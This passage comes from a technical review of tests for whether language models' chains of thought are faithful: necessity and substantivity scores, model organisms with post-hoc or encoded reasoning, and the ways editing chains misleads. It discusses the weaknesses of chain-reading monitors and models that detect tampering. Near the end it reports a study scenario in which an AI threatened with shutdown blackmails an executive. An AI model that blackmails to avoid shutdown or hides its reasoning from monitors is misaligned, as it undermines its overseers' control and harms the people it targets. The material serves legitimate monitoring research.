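The organisms had more obvious faults than an overseer is likely to meet in practice. The post-hoc organism is the clearest case. When Liu and colleagues removed its chain to measure necessity, they left the correct answer in its prompt. The model only had to copy that answer, so the answer's probability was bound to stay high. The result confirms that the score falls when the prompt contains the answer. It does not show that the score can detect a model that has worked out the answer in its layers, like the small Google model that had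 reached the answer Canberra before it wrote anything. A harder test would use a model trained first to answer the questions directly, with no hint in the prompt, and then to write chains as well.

The choice of puzzles also helped, because small models can rarely solve them without a chain. A healthy model should therefore have a high necessity score, which leaves plenty of room for a fault to lower it. But a healthy model can answer many ordinary questions without a chain, as Lanham and colleagues' model could on ARC Easy. It would then get low necessity scores, just as the post-hoc organism did, so a low score is a warning sign only on tasks where the model should need a chain. Liu and colleagues screened the puzzles on Qwen3-4B, but the organisms came from OLMo, which may need its chain more or less than Qwen does.

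The substantivity test was easy for a similar reason. The internalised organism is already prompted to produce irrelevant reasoning, so its prompt stayed the same when the test swapped in an irrelevant chain. Its own chain was also irrelevant, so the swap was unlikely to change the answer.

A person reading the chains would also have noticed all three faults. The internalised organism's chain is about the wrong puzzle, the encoded one describes a grid as a reef full of plankton, and the published post-hoc chain opens with "the correct answer is 2". Liu and colleagues argue that scores based on a model's own probabilities can reveal faults that are not visible in the text. That would be the scores' main advantage over a second model that reads the chain, but none of the organisms tests it.

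Angdembay and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to read 1,303 chains and rate how unfaithful each one was, without showing it the correct answers. Its ratings matched human labels with an AUC of 0.78, better than any of the automatic metrics they tried. It did better on chains that led to right answers (0.83) than on those that led to wrong ones (0.68). But the human annotators were also judging the written chain, so they and the model may miss the same cases of unfaithfulness.

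### Checks from outside

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) judges scores like these by their diagnosticity, which is how often they rank a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer. A good metric should give a higher score to an explanation that mentions her singing than to one that mentions her album sales. Zaman and Srivastava edit models to establish which explanation is faithful. According to Angdembay and colleagues, prominent metrics often failed to beat random scoring on this kind of test.

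Any check that uses artificial faults depends on whether they resemble natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues examined this for post-hoc reasoning, using a prompt very close to Liu and colleagues' prompt. They told a model the correct answer to a maths problem, asked for convincing steps that led to it, and trained probes to tell these chains from genuine solutions. The probes beat chance in all seven open models tested.

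The same probes failed on chains that people had labelled. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUC across layers was 0.56 for chains with right answers and 0.43 for chains with wrong ones. The probes had learned to recognise something in the artificial chains other than what people had marked as unfaithful.

Angdembay and colleagues had somewhat more success with a less direct method. They repeated problems that the model had got wrong, adding a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by the correct choice. They kept the chains in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In Llama, probes trained on these chains reached an average AUC of 0.62 on human-labelled chains with wrong answers. In a Qwen model, probes trained on the maths problems did not carry over at all, although there were signs of success with logic questions.

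These experiments show that success on a model that was handed the answer is weak evidence of success elsewhere. Because they used probes, they leave open whether the necessity score fails on natural post-hoc reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues recommend checking artificial examples against human-labelled ones before relying on them.

They also found that a relative of the necessity score ranked chains in the wrong order. This metric removes one step of the chain at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

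step-removal score = average over all steps of | p with the full chain − p with that step missing |

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. But among chains with right answers, those that people labelled faithful averaged 0.23, while those labelled post-hoc averaged about 0.41. Used as intended, the metric had an AUC of 0.33, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that has truly solved a problem can often fill in a missing step, so its answer stays the same, while a rationalisation built around a particular answer may fail when a step is missing.

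Human labels are an imperfect standard here, because an annotator can't see whether the model used its chain. But the metric also performed worse than chance on the hinted chains, which were labeled by an observed change of answer rather than by an annotator. Its AUC there was 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. Angdembay and colleagues warn that this second result is not fully independent evidence, because the genuine chains came from problems the model could already solve, and one would expect its answers to those to stay the same when a step is removed. They also cite Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), who found below-chance results for related metrics in models with a constructed ground truth.

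The necessity score removes the whole chain and compares log-probabilities, so it may not have this fault. A model without the chain should usually be unable to reconstruct the reasoning on the puzzles Liu and colleagues chose. It could often do so on easier problems, where a high score would be a poor guide to which chains are faithful.

### Comparing a model with itself

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that their scores measure causal influence, that a chain with none of the three faults may still be unfaithful, and that their tests should be used alongside other faithfulness tests. The scores also apply only to models that reason in text, so they would not work for a design such as Meta's Coconut, which passes intermediate results along as internal states instead of words.

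Removing a chain or inserting irrelevant text may also distort the scores, because it gives the model unfamiliar input. A model trained heavily on one chain format might do badly with any other, which would make its scores look better than they should. Model families may react differently, so a gap between two companies' models might reflect their training formats rather than the health of their reasoning.

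Liu and colleagues reply that they compare each organism only with the same model before the extra training. The two share a design, a size and most of their training history, so these cannot explain a difference in their scores. This is a good answer to the concern about model families. The comparison also suits a developer who wants to know whether the latest round of training has made a model's chains less useful, since the developer has the earlier checkpoints.

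One weakness of the reply, which Liu and colleagues concede, is that it assumes the original model had no serious faults. "Healthy" means only "before the training", so any fault already present would become part of the standard. The healthy control has the same problem, because nobody can verify that the original model's reasoning was sound. In probe experiments, Cox and colleagues often found the answer in small models before the chain began, which suggests that the assumption is false on some tasks.

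The other weakness is that training also makes irrelevant chains more familiar to the model. The internalised organism was trained on thousands of them, each followed by a correct answer. An irrelevant chain would therefore affect its answers less than the original model's, which would lower its substantivity score even if it had learned no hidden reasoning. Comparing the organism with the original model does not remove this effect. One way to measure it would be to train another copy of the original model on the same chains with random answers and see how far its substantivity score falls.

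## When does the log-probability arithmetic mislead?

A model can get a necessity score of 0.98 even if it would have given the same answer 99 times in 100 without writing a chain of thought, so even a score this high may not show that the model needs its chain. This happens because of how the formula turns two probabilities into one number, and better replacement text would not fix it.

### Saturation

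As before, x is the surprisal of the answer with the chain and y is its surprisal without it. If r is the ratio y ÷ x, dividing the top and bottom of the necessity formula by x gives:

score = (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

As the model becomes more certain of its answer after the chain, x shrinks towards 0 and r grows without limit. The score then approaches 1 almost regardless of the answer's probability without the chain. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9999 after the chain. The score is 0.98 if the probability without the chain is 0.99, 0.9997 if it is 0.5, and 0.99996 if it is 0.01. The scores for a model that barely needed its chain and a model that would rarely have given the answer without it differ by only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

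Chains usually end by stating the answer, so the answer's probability after the chain will often be close to 1. In the extreme case, software rounds it to exactly 1, and the score is then 1 for any answer that was less than certain without the chain. If the probability without the chain also rounds to 1, the formula divides 0 by 0.

### Four measures of the same change

There are at least three other ways to compare the two probabilities. The table applies all four to two cases. Log-probability differences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

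| | Case A | Case B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without chain | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Probability with chain | 0.9999 | 0.5 | |
| Normalised score | 0.98 | 0.74 | By what factor did the surprisal shrink? |
| Log-probability difference | 0.01 nats | 3.91 nats | By what factor did the probability grow? |
| Log-odds difference | 4.62 | 4.60 | By what factor did the odds grow? |
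| Probability difference | 0.01 | 0.49 | How much more often would the model give this answer? |

The normalised score ranks case A above case B, because the surprisal shrank about a hundredfold in A and less than sevenfold in B. The log-probability difference ranks B above A, because the answer became 50 times as likely in B but was already so likely in A that its probability could grow by only 1%.

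The change in log-odds is nearly the same in both cases. The odds on the answer rose about a hundredfold in each, from 99:1 to 9,999:1 in case A and from 1:99 to 1:1 in case B, so the chain acted like about equally strong evidence in both.

Of the four measures, the probability difference is the most useful to an overseer who wants to know whether the model could have reached its answer without the chain. The no-chain probability is even more direct, at 0.99 in case A and 0.01 in case B. The normalised score and the log-odds are suited to measuring how much the chain reduces the chance of a different answer. In case A, that chance fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which matters a lot if the model will answer the same kind of question a million times.

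### Trouble near certainty

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) ran into this problem with a related measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They left the text in place and blocked attention, which the network uses to draw on earlier tokens. To look for a direct route from question to answer, they stopped the answer from attending to the prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. In a model they had trained to repair code, the size of this shift depended strongly on the model's initial certainty, but did not simply rise or fall with it. They concluded that the measure partly reflected certainty itself.

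The preferred alternative is a necessity score based on gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each earlier token would affect the answer. The score is the share of this sensitivity that falls on the chain. The matching score for the prompt varied much more smoothly with certainty.

Jia and colleagues also tested a measure close to the plain log-probability difference. They compared the log-probability of each possible answer with the chain available and with it blocked, then averaged the differences, weighting each answer by its probability with the chain available. They applied the measure to two open models on graduate-level science questions, using only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The log-probability measure ranked the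 two models in the opposite order, which Jia and colleagues took as a sign of bias.

The measure may have been correct about whether the models needed their chains, though. The hint was still in the prompt when the chain was blocked, so a model could follow it directly, even if its chain had discussed the hint openly. The gradient score put the models in the expected order, but it adds up sensitivity over tokens, so a longer chain can get a larger share just because of its length. One pair of models isn't enough evidence to decide which measure is better.

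### Answers of several tokens

The surprisal of an answer is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have higher surprisal. The normalised score cancels this effect of length. If every token has a surprisal of 0.1 nats with the chain and 0.4 without it, the score is 0.6 whether the answer has two tokens or twenty, but the plain log-probability difference is ten times as large for the longer answer.

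Formatting does not cancel out of the score, because removing the chain can affect the probabilities of the format and the answer differently. Suppose the experimenter scores the phrase "The answer is 1228". The opening words have a negative log-probability of 0.01 nats with the chain and 2.0 without it, perhaps because a model that has not reasoned yet is more likely to begin with "Let me work this out". The number has a negative log-probability of 0.05 nats in both cases. The totals are 0.06 and 2.05, which give a score of 0.94, even though the number was equally predictable with and without the chain.

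The remedy is a prefill, which is text that the experimenter places in the model's turn for the model to continue. If both conditions are prefilled with "The answer is", only the number is scored, and the score is 0. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed prefill that ends just where the answer begins.

They then read the probability of only the next token, which takes little compute but creates another problem. The right answer 1228 and the wrong answer 1218 may both begin with the token "12", so a high probability for that token does not show which answer the model is more likely to give. Scalena and colleagues found such collisions in about 9% of cases on average, and they discarded every chain in which one occurred.

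### One answer, several wordings

A model can also write the same number as "1228" or "1,228". After a chain that uses the first form, it might give "1228" a probability of 0.95 and "1,228" a probability of 0.04. Without the chain, the probabilities might be 0.50 and 0.49. Scoring only "1228" gives a necessity score of 0.86. Adding the probabilities of the two forms gives 0.99 with or without the chain, so the necessity score is 0.

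Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable form of an answer works for short numbers but soon becomes impractical for formulas or sentences. An alternative is to let the model write an answer and check whether it is equivalent to the original, as Scalena and colleagues did. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem because the answer is a single letter. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the scores of the answer options to add up to 1, then takes the probability difference. This removes the effect of a model's tendency to write something other than a letter, but it also hides how often the model would do so.

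### The model's own answer or the correct one

Liu and colleagues score the model's own answer, which is the right choice for finding out what that answer depended on. Scoring the correct answer instead shows whether the chain was useful, and the two scores can have opposite signs.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) contains a simple example. A question has two possible answers, and at first the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two reasoning tokens, chosen at random. After one token, the probability of the correct answer is 0.9, and after the other it is 0.1. The model always becomes more certain, but half the time it becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

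Three ways of measuring what this reasoning achieved give three results:

- **Accuracy:** no change, because the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is still 0.5.
- **Log-probability of the correct answer:** a mean change of −0.51 nats, because the fall to 0.1 costs more on a logarithmic scale than the rise to 0.9 gains.
- **Log-probability of the answer the model samples:** a mean change of +0.37 nats, because the model usually picks the answer that its reasoning has just made more likely.

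A positive result for the sampled answer is correct, because the model's answers do depend on this reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning helped. *Think or Not?* (2025) separates the two by measuring both the fall in uncertainty over all candidate answers and the change for the correct one. Readers need to check the sign of the second measure, because the published formula gives a negative number when the correct answer becomes more likely.

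### Averages over questions

A normalised score gives every question the same weight, regardless of how much the chain mattered. The average score for cases A and B is 0.86. Adding up their surprisals before applying the formula gives 0.74, because case B supplies nearly all of the surprisal. Both figures are correct, but the average gives case A half the weight even though the chain hardly mattered there. With enough questions like case A, a model that rarely needs its chain could get a higher average than one that constantly needs it.

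Scalena and colleagues normalise probabilities instead of surprisals. They set the model's confidence without a chain to 0 and its confidence after the full chain to 1, then track confidence on this scale sentence by sentence. The normalised value becomes unstable when the two end points are close together, so they drop cases where the gap is under 0.5, along with questions the model gets right without a chain. This would exclude case A. The filtering suits their purpose, which is to find the point in a chain where the answer settles, but the remaining cases cannot show how often a model needs its chain.

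### When the interface hides probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, but an experimenter can still compare accuracy, count changed answers, or ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

Repeated sampling detects large effects well. With 20 samples in each condition, the effect in case B would be obvious and the effect in case A would almost certainly be missed, which matters little if the aim is to find out whether the model needs its chain. The log-probability formulas are harder to apply to such counts. If the original answer never appears in 20 samples without the chain, its estimated probability is 0, which has no logarithm, although its true probability could easily be 10%.

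Small samples can also let through questions that the model often answers correctly without reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) treated a chain as necessary if the model got at least four of five attempts wrong without it. A question that the model answers correctly half the time without reasoning would still pass this filter 19% of the time.

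Probabilities carry more detail than changed answers. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* reports the diagnosticity of both versions of the filler test. On fact-checking questions, the version that counts changed answers ranked the faithful explanation higher 0.8% of the time, and the version that uses probabilities did so 82.4% of the time. This gap overstates the advantage of using probabilities, because the comparison counts ties as failures and a test that can only output 0 or 1 usually gives both explanations the same score. Splitting the ties evenly would presumably have brought the first version close to 50%. On the other three tasks, the version that uses probabilities scored between 43% and 55%, about what guessing would achieve.

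Another workaround is to feed the hidden model's question, chain and answer to an open model and use the open model's probabilities. Jia and colleagues tried this and warn that the necessity score then describes the open model instead of the hidden one. If the open model can solve the problem from the question alone, the score will be low even if the hidden model relied heavily on its chain.

### Is the mean gain mutual information?

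Some papers describe the usefulness of a chain as mutual information, which is how much the chain reveals about the answer, on average, to someone who already knows the question. The formula looks almost the same as the log-probability difference. Let p be the probability of the answer after the chain, as before, and let p̄ be the probability of the same answer averaged over all the chains that the model might write for this question, with likelier chains counting for more. Then:

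mutual information = average of (ln p − ln p̄)

The average is over chains and answers sampled from the model. The necessity test subtracts ln p′ instead, where p′ is the probability in the no-CoT condition, in which the model must answer at once. Adding and subtracting ln p̄ shows what difference this makes:

mean gain = average of (ln p − ln p′)
= average of (ln p − ln p̄) + average of (ln p̄ − ln p′)
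= mutual information + D

The extra term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the probabilities of the model's usual answers are from those of the answers it gives when it cannot reason first. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The mean gain therefore equals the mutual information only when removing the chain leaves the overall mix of answers unchanged. That was true in the example with two reasoning tokens, where both the gain and the mutual information are 0.37 nats.

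The mean log-probability gain from a chain can differ greatly from the mutual information between the chain and the answer. Suppose the model gives 1228 a probability of 1 as the answer to 264 + 964 after any chain it writes, and a probability of 0.15 without a chain. The mean gain is 1.90 nats, but the mutual information is zero because the answer is the same whichever chain the model writes.

The equation also shows that the mean gain can't be negative when the experimenter scores sampled answers, because neither of its terms can be. This holds even for chains that lead the model to wrong answers, so only the size of the gain is informative.

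In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the correct comparison term. They estimate p̄ by averaging over 16 of the model's own chains for the same question and use the resulting information estimate as a training reward. Because the chain being scored is one of the 16, the information estimate for a single answer cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.77 nats.

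Anwar and colleagues write that if a task requires a chain, the mutual information must be positive. The sum above is an exception, so the claim holds only if different chains can lead to different answers. They also point out that positive mutual information does not prove the task requires a chain, since a chain that was written to justify the answer, or that quotes it, is also informative about it.

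Other papers use "mutual information" more loosely. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines a chain's utility as mutual information but estimates it from the fall in the model's uncertainty as it reads more of one chain, starting from the question alone, so the estimate does not average over chains. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) uses the term for the link between a model's internal states and the correct answer, and does not compare having a chain with not having one.

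### Measures that disagree

If different tests all measured one underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training three open models on the chains that scored best on one test and then measuring scores on the other three tests. Scores on another test improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Unrelated tests would improve together about half the time by chance, so the overlap is real but modest. Some conflict is expected, because a good score for adding mistakes requires the answer to change when the text changes, while a good score for paraphrasing requires it to stay the same.

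Tests can also disagree because they apply to different chains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took chains that had failed to mention a hint and also gave them the filler test and an unlearning test, which made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one small Llama model, the unlearning test judged at least half the chains faithful on every task. A small Gemma model showed the reverse pattern, doing better on the filler test than on the unlearning test.

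The unlearning test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. Those are largely the chains that a filler test would classify as unnecessary. The two pass rates therefore describe different sets of chains, and comparing them directly gives little evidence about which test is right.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a necessity or substantivity score only if the report includes:

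- both log-probabilities, with and without the chain, from which a reader can calculate any of the four measures
- the exact text scored, any prefill, and the treatment of equivalent wordings
- the full prompt in each condition, since the instruction not to reason may itself change the answer's format
- whether the scored answer is the model's own or the correct one, and the sampling settings that produced it
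- accuracy in each condition
- the method of averaging, the spread of scores, and the number of questions dropped, with reasons

Rankings of models need an extra check because they can change with the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automatic methods to judge whether chains acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. On the same 10,276 cases, the methods gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models by one method and seventh by another, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends giving a range across several methods instead of a single figure. The same advice applies to log-probability scores, since switching from the normalised score to the log-probability difference reverses the order of cases A and B.

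## Does removing or replacing the reasoning change anything else?

Removing or replacing a chain also changes other things in the text, and some of these affect the answer on their own. Every formula so far counts the whole change in the answer's probability as an effect of losing the reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' necessity test, for example, the instruction not to reason appears only when the chain is removed, so the score combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of losing the chain.

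The table gives the main side effects and the direction in which each is likely to push the scores.

| What else changes | Why this affects the answer | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction not to reason | The model rarely met such a request in training | Raises necessity |
| An empty chain | A model trained always to reason has seldom answered from this point | Raises necessity |
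| A chain about something else | Unfamiliar text makes the model less certain of what follows | Raises substantivity |
| The format of the answer | Some probability moves to other openings or wordings | Raises both |
| A conflict between the inserted text and the question | The model may follow the text, or disregard it | Raises or lowers substantivity |

A conflict between the replacement text and the question can raise or lower the substantivity score. Suppose the calendar paragraph that replaces the working for 264 + 964 ends with "so the answer is 14". The model may copy the 14, which makes 1228 less likely and raises the score. Or it may ignore the paragraph and add the numbers directly, which lowers the score even if the model had taken the sum from its own chain in the original run.

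Most of these side effects raise the scores, which makes a model look more dependent on its chain than it is. Overestimating this dependence is more dangerous than underestimating it for anyone who monitors models by reading their chains. A fixed prefill removes much of the format problem, though some fillers completely disrupt the answer's format. The other side effects are harder to remove.

### Foreign text makes a model less certain

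In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts. They then measured each model's uncertainty about the next token as it read all the replies. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own replies. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion.

Part of the cause seems to be an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When G. and Lindsey artificially changed this signal, the model's uncertainty changed too. A model therefore becomes less sure of what comes next when it reads a run of tokens it would not have chosen, whatever those tokens mean.

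Even a small loss of certainty could greatly change the normalised scores. Suppose foreign text alone raises the surprisal of an answer from 0.01 to 0.11 nats, which lowers its probability from 99% to about 90%. The substantivity score is then 0.83, although the model has lost no reasoning that it needed. Larger models reacted more strongly to foreign text, so a large model could look more dependent on its chain than a small one for that reason alone.

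The same effect could lower paraphrasability scores, because a different model rewords the reasoning. The encoded organism's average scores were close enough to zero for this to be a concern. But G. and Lindsey studied chat replies rather than reasoning, and averaged over all tokens, so we don't know how large the effect on a final answer is.

### Can models tell that someone changed their reasoning?

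A model that recognised text it had not written in its chain of thought might lose confidence, and it might also infer that it was being tested and deliberately change its answer.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, could tell when their reasoning had been altered. The questions came from graduate-level science, a broad set of exams and a maths competition. In the main experiments, they altered half of the chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some changes were drastic, such as deleting the second half of the chain or swapping in another model's chain for the same question. Another change inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

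Without a warning, the models did no better than guessing at detecting changes to the chain. When the prompt warned them that someone might have changed it, they generally did only modestly better, and many of these differences could have been due to chance. This was true on most of the science and exam questions even when half the chain was missing. The models also detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing oddities in the reasoning, not departures from their own style.

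In another experiment, the models were told what kind of change had been made and asked where it was. On the exam questions, they found the rainforest sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted or reworded step only a few per cent of the time. They seem to have noticed the rainforest sentence mainly because it was irrelevant. In a variant of the detection experiment, the inserted sentence was on topic but did not follow from the step before, and accuracy fell below chance.

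These results make it unlikely that open models of this generation deliberately game the tests. They are less reassuring about the substantivity test, which fills the whole chain with the kind of text the models found easiest to spot. Napa and colleagues did not try replacing a chain with one about a different problem. They also could not test the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot prefill those models' reasoning. They expect those models to be better at detection.

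Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, partly got around this by putting a block of "thinking" into the visible reply. They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's choice was stable. They then inserted the start of a chain that argued for the other option and let the model continue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. When asked afterwards whether any of its text had come from someone else, it detected about a third of the insertions and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95%.

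Models often did not both detect the change and resist it. In about a quarter of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted argument but later identified the text as its own. Researchers would miss these cases if they only asked models about tampering. Such resistance lowers the substantivity score because the original answer stays likely. It may be weaker on reasoning problems, though, because a model doesn't have to work out a stable preference as it does the answer to a problem.

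Some clues that a message is not the model's own come from the experimenter's software. In one of Wang and colleagues' other experiments, the testing program added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own. The raw text that the model receives is therefore worth checking.

### An edit can change how the model computes

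Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, argue that a model may rely on a step in normal use and stop relying on it once someone alters it. The study, from Brown University, used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, and sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain goes:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The experimenters changed one digit, so that the second step began 611 + 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 next. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time across the steps they tested, but only 21.1% of the time on the second step. The usual conclusion would be that the model mostly ignores the content of this step.

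Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the error and bypassing it. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unedited sums, then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed the edited chain. It followed the edit 73.3% of the time. To check whether fixing the attention alone caused this, they repeated the experiment with patterns recorded on edited sums, and the model followed the edit 14.7% of the time.

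These results suggest that the model normally reads the number in this step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. Editing the text therefore understated how much the step matters in an ordinary run. The evidence is strongest for this step of one easy task. Kang and colleagues found similar but mostly weaker patterns in a few other steps. The chains also followed a fixed template, so even the unedited ones were not quite the model's own.

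When the model could continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of a hand-labelled sample of 60 continuations and carried the error through to the answer in 3.3%. In most of the others, it reached the right answer without openly correcting the error. For example, given the false start 252 + 500 for the sum 252 + 175, it subtracted 325 to get 427. Kang and colleagues warn that even the open corrections are hard to interpret, because a model that already had the answer might produce the same text.

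Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, report a bias in the opposite direction. Their questions required a model to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names. They changed the name in one step either by editing the text or by leaving the text alone and replacing the network's internal state at that name with the state from a run where the name was different. In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the answer implied by the new name 88.2% of the time, and replacing the internal state did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was about 20 points on the shortest chains and 7 on the longest.

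They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, but the gap could also mean the internal method understates it. After an internal intervention, the original name is still in the text, and the model can read it again. Even when applied to the underlying fact in the prompt, the internal method changed the answer only 83% of the time, so it could hardly have matched the 88.2%.

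The models followed edited text 21% of the time on one step of the sums and 88% of the time on the trails of names. A likely reason is that a model can check a small sum quickly but has to search a list of facts again to check a name. If so, editing understates dependence on the reasoning mainly where the model can easily check the step.

### Using a chain without needing it

A model may read its answer off its chain in the original run, then compute the same answer directly from the question once the chain is removed. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the chain in the original run. Similarly, someone who used a calculator to add 264 and 964 may still get 1228 by doing the sum mentally when the calculator is taken away.

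A low necessity score cannot distinguish this model from one that ignored its chain. If both are almost as likely to answer 1228 without the chain as with it, both score close to zero. The score shows that the model could have reached the answer without the chain, but not whether it did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough, so removing one makes no difference.

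How much this matters depends on the tester's question. An overseer can take a low score at face value when asking whether a model *could* have reached its answer without visible reasoning, but a researcher can't do so when asking whether the chain had any effect on the answer.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) looked for direct routes using tasks whose written steps fully determine the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false and adding up their weights. In another, it traces a short computer program line by line and states the output. The researchers edited the written steps and checked whether the final answer changed to match.

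Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 models tested, gave a grade that matched its own rubric 83% of the time, and did so both before and after the edit 70% of the time. On the programs, the figures were 74% and 16%. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so a model good at code could work out the output from them and ignore the edited trace. Grading was hard without a rubric, with an average accuracy of 27% across all the models, compared with 82% on a fact-checking task where models often failed to follow edits.

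In some of these failures, models may have followed the edited steps but got the final calculation wrong. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool did that calculation from the same steps.

In a related experiment, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) replaced the network's internal states at the chain's tokens with states from a run without a chain, then measured how much the answer's likelihood changed. In small pilot tests, the change was often slight, especially on question answering, though parts of the chain mattered in some arithmetic and logic problems. This again shows that the model can bypass its chain, but not whether it did so before the experimenter interfered.

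### Controls that isolate the effect of the swap

Researchers can measure the side effects of editing by making a change that should not affect the answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes such placebo edits, which preserve a problem's meaning, in tests on arithmetic, logic circuits and networks of connected points. If a placebo edit disturbs the answer almost as much as a real one, most of the real edit's effect comes from editing the text at all, rather than from the change in meaning.

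For the substantivity test, a natural control is another chain that the same model wrote for the same question. Such a chain is familiar in style and on topic, and it leads to an answer in the usual format. An experimenter could compare the answer's probability after three texts:

- the original chain
- a second chain by the same model for the same question
- a chain by the same model for a different question

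The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the result depends on that particular chain. The difference between the last two shows how much it depends on having any relevant reasoning, with the model's style held constant. All three conditions should use the same instruction.

The control needs only one or two extra samples per question, but it has drawbacks. The second chain may reach a different answer, which would rightly lower the probability of the first answer. Keeping only chains that reach the same answer avoids this, but it favours easy questions, and a chain that states the answer will keep it likely even if its steps have no effect. The third text is also still out of place, so the control reduces the effect of unfamiliarity without removing it.

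No similar control exists for an empty chain. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a setting that turns reasoning off, which should make answering directly less unusual for them. For other models, an experimenter could first train the model on some direct answers, but the training might also teach it to solve the problems without a chain.

### Resampling instead of editing by hand

Another remedy is to let the model write the replacement text. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues cut a chain just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there many times. They then compare the outcomes of the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. This method builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure the importance of individual sentences.

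The main comparison with hand editing used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's chains or the same model's chains in other runs. They also resampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

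The hand-written and borrowed sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. About a quarter of the hand-written and borrowed sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than those from a different model, so a sentence had to fit what came before it, not just match the model's style.

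Familiarity may not be the only explanation. In one published example, the hand-written sentence is a general "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to a particular guess about a passcode. A more specific objection might change a plan regardless of who wrote it.

The advantage was also less clear on maths problems. Resampled sentences had a slightly larger effect on average than hand-written ones, but 32% of them had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 9% of the hand-written ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on its context than changing strategy does.

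A model often restates an idea after the experimenter has removed it, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere later in the chain.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. They ran 100 continuations for each sentence, so a 50-sentence chain would need 5,000, while a necessity test only requires scoring the answer once more. They consider the method better suited to research than to live monitoring. Resampling also cannot replace the necessity test because, like mutual information, it shows no effect when every chain leads to the same answer.

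### Unlearning what a step says

After a sentence is deleted from a chain, the model can still use the fact it stated, such as that metals conduct electricity. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the information from the model's parameters. This is the unlearning test from the previous section, where its results differed from the filler test's.

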